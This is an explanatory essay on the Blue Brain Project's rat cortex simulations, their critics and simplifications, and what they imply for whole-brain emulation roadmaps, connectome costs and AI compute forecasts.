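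Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, objected that the model explains little about what the cortex does. "The complexity of the model far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured," he said in Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*. In 2012 his own group had published Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million much simpler neurons. Unlike the Blue Brain circuit, Spaun performs tasks on which it can be tested, such as recognising handwritten digits and remembering lists, and it writes its answers with a simulated arm.

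Markram and colleagues simulated circuits of different sizes, measured in minicolumns, which are thin vertical groups of about 100 neurons. The calcium level at which the transition occurred fell as the circuit grew and levelled off at around 300 minicolumns, roughly the size of the block. They took this as evidence that a network of this size is the smallest functional unit the cortex needs to process information. But the circuit had no long-range connections and was not processing information for any purpose. The experiment shows only how large an isolated piece of cortex must be before further growth has little effect on its activity patterns.

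MindBlog's *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?* (2015) called the static reconstruction "a waste of money" because the connections in a living brain keep changing. The 2015 model does lack this plasticity, but that is a minor fault in simulations that last only a few seconds.

Markram told Scientific American that the model was an imperfect first draft, which would improve as new data came in. He also complained of "a climate of extreme prejudice based on second-hand information", and said that people could now judge the science for themselves, which was fair because the team had put its data and models online. Some outsiders accepted the work as a first draft. NeuroBanter's *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015) applauded a "Herculean effort" but said it was too early to know how useful it would be.

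Researchers have since used the circuit in further studies. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* reports that random transmitter release makes the model's activity diverge chaotically, but that weak thalamic input can still produce precisely timed spikes. Markram had promised this kind of result, which depends on switching off one source of noise throughout the circuit. Experimenters cannot do that in a piece of living cortex. However, the hub-neuron study ran on the project's own supercomputer, and later use by people close to the project is weaker evidence of the model's value than use by its critics would be.

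### Simpler versions of the circuit

If a simpler model behaves the same way, the extra detail is not needed to produce that behaviour. This idea has some support for single cells. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* discusses an earlier dispute between Markram and Dharmendra Modha, who had built a large simulation with simpler neurons. The article notes that a model neuron that only adds up weighted inputs approximates many real neurons well but fails badly for some.

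Irregular firing does not need Blue Brain's level of detail. *Cyclic transitions between higher order motifs underlie sustained asynchronous spiking* (Bojanek, Zhu and MacLean, 2020) describes networks of 5,000 spiking neurons, with connection statistics taken from the neocortex, that also fired irregularly and at low rates. With the same wiring, activity continued from some starting voltages and died out from others. *Transitions between asynchronous and synchronous states* (Fasoli, Cattani and Panzeri, 2017) develops a theory of asynchronous and synchronous activity in even simpler models, small circuits whose units have only a firing rate. Neither group was trying to reproduce the rat circuit, so their work shows only that these general kinds of activity can arise in much simpler systems.

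In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (2016), Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues, including Markram, replaced every detailed neuron in the 2015 circuit with a point neuron, which has no branches. They moved all the synapses to the cell body and filtered the synaptic currents to imitate the effect of the missing dendrites. They then fitted each point neuron to the behaviour of its detailed counterpart. The simplified circuit was slightly less prone to runaway activity but otherwise agreed well with the original across a range of simulated experiments.

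Once the circuit exists, then, most of the activity that the team reported does not require calculating voltage in hundreds of segments per cell, which supports the critics on an important point. But the researchers needed the detailed model to derive and fit the simple version. They fitted it around one chosen state of activity, so it may fail in conditions far from that state. It also cannot show what happens inside a dendrite.

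### The larger cortex models

Blue Brain's later model of the rat's touch cortex extends the 2015 method to 4.2 million neurons in eight subregions, with 13.2 billion synapses. In *Modeling and Simulation of Neocortical Micro- and Mesocircuitry* (2023), Isbister, Ecker and colleagues used a single set of parameters to reproduce results from several more laboratory experiments, including precisely timed responses to stimuli and the spread of activity from one area to another. They also began to address the selective connections that the original algorithm left out, by building an alternative version of the wiring in which inhibitory cells connect to their targets according to rules found with electron microscopes.

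The larger model still lacks input from most of the brain. Isbister's team replaced that input with randomly varying injections, and adjusted their strength for each layer and class of cell until the firing rates were in the right proportion to those recorded in living animals. This is more systematic than the steady current used in 2015, and it makes the tuning explicit. The model is now fitted to the firing rates, so they no longer count as a test of it, though the responses to stimuli still do.

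*Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* uses a seven-block piece of this larger cortex, with 163,528 cells, to add one of the features missing in 2015. Its simulations apply a constant current to each cell at about 95% of its firing threshold. The researchers report adjusting the current and the calcium to imitate the state of a living animal.

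## How emulation roadmaps and AI forecasts use the project

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap, seven years before the *Cell* paper, Blue Brain was still mostly a plan. They give it two sentences in a survey of large simulations, describing it as a column of about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses on a supercomputer with 8,000 processors. An appendix lists it again without a running time, only the note "Not documented?". The survey also includes a larger model, run by another team in 2006, which had 22 million neurons with six compartments each and took 5,942 seconds to compute one second of activity.

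The roadmap therefore does not depend on Blue Brain's results, but it anticipates many of the problems that Markram's team would meet. It notes that modellers of the day did not base their models on scanned data and drew the differences between neurons from a preset random distribution. Researchers estimated wiring from how close the fibres came to each other, although the shapes of neurons do not reliably predict how strongly they affect one another. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor, and under an electron microscope they look the same as working ones. Different sets of ion-channel strengths can also give a model neuron the same behaviour.

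For these reasons Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating a model's parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue". At the end of the roadmap, they name computing power and funding for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold emulation back. This doesn't contradict the first statement, because it applies only if the research succeeds. But a reader who remembers only the second statement will expect emulation to arrive once computers are fast enough.

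### The computing estimate

To run a human brain at Blue Brain's level of detail (level 5), Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ compartments, about 10,000 for each neuron. They multiply as follows:

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ time steps per second = 10²² operations per second

They then ask when a given budget would buy that much computing. If they extrapolate from supercomputer prices, a dollar buys ten times as much every 3.7 years, compared with every 6.4 years for commodity computers. A budget of $1 billion is a thousand times $1 million, or three tenfold steps, so it brings the date forward by 11.1 years on the supercomputer trend or 19.1 years on the commodity trend.

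| Budget | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2033 | 2068 |
| $1 billion | about 2022 | about 2049 |

These are the earliest dates at which somebody could afford the hardware. Emulation would be possible then only if the data and models were also ready. The earliest date is close to Markram's own date of 2023.

The hardware did not arrive on the faster schedule. In November 2026 the fastest ranked supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, performed 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 4,500 times slower than the required 10²². Better software could not close the gap, since the machine's theoretical peak is 2.736 × 10¹⁸ (TOP500, 2026). If computers at LineShine's price improved at the roadmap's faster rate, they would reach 10²² in about 2040.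 At the slower rate, they would reach it in about 2050.

The target itself is probably too high, because the calculation appears to contain a mistake. The roadmap gives the 10³ operations as the number needed to simulate one compartment for a millisecond. A second has 1,000 milliseconds, so the multiplier should be 10³, not 10⁴, and the total should be 10²¹. An appendix contains a different error in a calculation based on nearly the same model. It multiplies 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,200 operations but doesn't convert milliseconds to seconds, so it arrives at 1.2 × 10¹⁸. By that figure, LineShine could already run a human brain. With consistent units, both calculations give about 10²¹, and LineShine is roughly 500 times too slow.

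The roadmap estimates that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so the corrected requirement for a mouse is about 10¹⁸. LineShine's headline speed is high enough for that. However, the ranking measures arithmetic, and brain simulations also require moving a lot of data between processors and memory. Xinhua reports that LineShine reached only 1% of its headline speed on a second benchmark that depends more on memory.

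### Why the bottleneck moved to data

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, seventeen years after the roadmap. They reverse the roadmap's emphasis because they consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than computing. Computing still matters, mainly because of memory and the connections between processors.

They discuss Blue Brain in their chapter on the mouse, although it modelled rats, because its methods influenced later mouse models. They call the project pioneering and its inferred wiring "a significant limitation", but accept that the team had little choice, since no comprehensive map of the wiring existed at the time. They also cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's objection that Blue Brain's approach aims for a brain that is realistic only "in the statistical sense". They criticise the tests of the larger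 cortex model as well. The model represents touch cortex outside the whisker region, but some tests used whisker stimulation and others used stimuli typical of the visual cortex.

Maximilian Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, also wrote a companion essay for a general audience, *Building Brains on a Computer*, which does not mention Blue Brain. The essay uses the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, to explain the data problem. Scientists published the worm's wiring in 1986, and a single computer chip of that decade could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. If computing power were the main obstacle, somebody would have built a good model of the worm long ago.

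Researchers lack enough measurements to set the model's parameters. The best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and fewer than a third when it can crawl freely, because it twists too much for software to follow the cells. In a mouse, light scatters in the tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect any foreseeable technology to record all of the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons at once. They conclude that emulating a mouse will require using the structure and molecules of its neurons to predict how they behave, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

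The problem is just as clear in a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, which is far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model therefore included almost none of the data needed to copy a human brain.

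### What a wiring diagram would cost

Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and having people correct the software's mistakes in tracing the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole job could take up to 17 years.

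Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough. He bases this on three advances. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer so that its finest parts are visible under ordinary light microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins, which makes each one easier to follow. Google's PATHFINDER software checks whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape, and cuts human work by a factor of about 80.

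If PATHFINDER achieved the same saving across a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7 to 21 billion for correction would fall to between about $90 million and $260 million, no more than the cost of imaging. A total of $100 million is more ambitious, since it allows about $1.40 per neuron for all the work, while Schons puts the current cost of correction alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. He also gives a more cautious figure for the first mouse connectome, "low hundreds of millions", and estimates by simple scaling that the first human one would cost about $100 billion.

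These estimates cover only the wiring. To set a model's parameters, researchers would ideally record brain activity in the same animal before slicing its brain, but such paired datasets are rare and expensive. One for a larval zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

### Fruit flies with measured wiring

The fruit fly best shows what measured wiring adds to a model, because researchers have mapped its entire adult brain. Before that map existed, two groups built models from about 14 to 15% of the fly's neurons and estimated the connections from the cells' shapes and positions, much as Blue Brain did. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these models had limited power to predict the activity of particular neurons or circuits. The missing neurons and the estimated connections could each have caused this.

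In 2024, Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and colleagues published a model of more than 127,400 fly neurons and their 50 million synapses, all taken from the measured connectome. The model uses simple level 4 neurons, without Blue Brain's compartments. The team used other data to predict whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets, and took the relative strength of each connection from the connectome.

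The researchers had only one number left to fit, a global factor for synapse strength. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

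This is a much more demanding test than the ones Blue Brain passed, because many of the predictions concern what particular neurons do. It is also narrow, because feeding and grooming are well-studied behaviours with fairly direct circuits, and the model does not simulate flight, courtship or learning. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it has no gap junctions and almost no neuromodulation. Still, a model with very simple cells and measured connections predicted the roles of individual neurons, which Blue Brain's model, with elaborate cells and inferred connections, could not be expected to do.

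A wiring map alone is not always enough to model a circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system using partial wiring maps. They did not know many properties of the cells, so they trained the model to detect motion in film clips and let the training set the missing values. The trained model reproduced known features of the fly's visual neurons, such as which ones prefer a particular direction of movement. Its performance depended heavily on having the correct connections and on knowing which of them were inhibitory. This suggests that researchers can work around some missing measurements, at least where they know what a circuit is for, which they do not for most of the mammalian cortex.

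### The mouse cortex on a supercomputer

The nearest successor to Blue Brain's simulations is a model of the entire mouse cortex, which the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese partners announced in November 2025. It runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (Dueweke, 2025). That is about as many neurons as a real mouse cortex has, and more than twice as many as Blue Brain's largest cortex model. As in Blue Brain, each neuron has many compartments, and the Allen Institute says the simulation tracks ion flows and voltages within them.

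The simulation's wiring is not a copy of any mouse's. According to GeekWire, the team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between brain areas. The team could not have used a complete connectome, because the largest densely mapped piece of mouse cortex is a cubic millimetre. Anton Arkhipov, an institute researcher who worked on the project and co-wrote the 2025 report, called the simulation "a technical milestone". That description is fair, because the simulation shows that a computer can run a detailed model with as many cells as a mouse cortex. The number of neurons is therefore no longer the difficulty for this animal.

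### Does Blue Brain show that emulation will be slow?

The pessimistic argument begins with undisputed facts. Markram promised a human brain within ten years, and the project ran for almost twenty and ended without a working brain of any species. To conclude from them that emulation is far away, we must also assume that Blue Brain seriously attempted it and that whatever stopped the project would stop others too.

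The first assumption fits Markram's speeches much better than it fits the project's method. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan is to scan one brain and build the model from the scan. One of their early milestones is a "partial emulation", a small circuit built from the scanned data of a particular brain "rather than species data". Blue Brain combined measurements from many animals, inferred the connections and never scanned an individual brain, so it did not try the roadmap's route, let alone fail at it. It also lacked the resources that route might need. Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion, many times the Swiss funding requested for Blue Brain for 2013 to 2016.

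The other assumption is harder to dismiss. A scan would replace the inferred connections but leave many of the other gaps in Blue Brain's data. An electron microscope shows little about which ion channels a neuron has or which receptors sit at its synapses. Blue Brain's researchers had to estimate many of these properties even though they could record from living cells. A team that starts with a dead, sliced brain will have to infer them from its structure, perhaps with the help of molecular labels.

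The worm is better evidence for this difficulty than Blue Brain is. Its connections have been public for four decades, and it has about one hundredth as many neurons as the 2015 model, yet there is still no faithful emulation of it. Optimists can answer, as Schons does, that the worm is unusually hard to record from. They can also answer that the fly model worked surprisingly well with very crude model neurons. The two sides therefore disagree about whether researchers can learn to infer what neurons do from what they look like. Blue Brain had not produced a working brain by the end of 2024. That does not settle the question, but the project's years of work on missing parameters show why it matters.

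Blue Brain's history counts against forecasting brain emulation from the growth of computing power. Markram's chart used the expected growth to set dates for simulating whole brains, but the hardware turned out to be the easier part. Schons relies more on the cost of collecting data. If emulating a brain of under a million neurons works first, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. The costs could easily be ten times higher, he says, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, without any individual's memories or personality.

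### Emulation and forecasts of AI

Some people concerned about the risks of advanced AI hope emulation could help. An emulated person might have human values from the start, and copies of trusted researchers could work on making AI safe. Schons took up the subject for a similar reason, but the speed of AI development has made him less certain. His dates put human emulations in the late 2040s at the earliest, so they could help only if AI took at least that long to become dangerous.

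A very capable AI might speed up emulation research. Schons doubts that it would do so as much as one might expect, because laboratories must still fix, expand, stain and image physical tissue, and chemistry limits how quickly they can do it. If this is right, emulation is more likely to follow advanced AI than to help produce it.

Forecasters also use the brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. The best-known estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's, from a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. This is ten million times less than the roadmap's 10²² for a level 5 emulation. The two figures are compatible because Carlsmith was asking what it takes to match the brain's abilities, and a program may do that without calculating the voltage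 in every stretch of dendrite. A forecaster who used the computing requirements of Blue Brain's methods to predict when AI would match humans would probably greatly overestimate the computing power needed.

The leading AI systems of 2026 support this distinction. Schons points out that large language models do not reproduce the brain's architecture, just as aeroplanes do not reproduce the feathers and muscles of birds. AI developers did not need a connectome or a model of the cortex to build these systems, so slow progress at Blue Brain was never a reason to expect slow progress in AI.

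Brain research could still contribute to AI without producing an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that engineers might benefit if they could simulate the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently enough to use them as a general learning system. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that work towards emulation might first produce brain-inspired AI that its makers did not fully understand.

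Markram is now trying to build such AI commercially. He co-founded inait, a Swiss company that develops AI from digital models of the brain. In March 2025 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft, initially aimed at finance and robotics. The 2015 circuit offers little support for this plan, since it had no long-term plasticity and performed no task. Any commercial advantage would have to come from what Markram and his colleagues have added since. Customers could check for one by comparing inait's system with a conventional AI on the same task, regardless of how biologically realistic the underlying model is.
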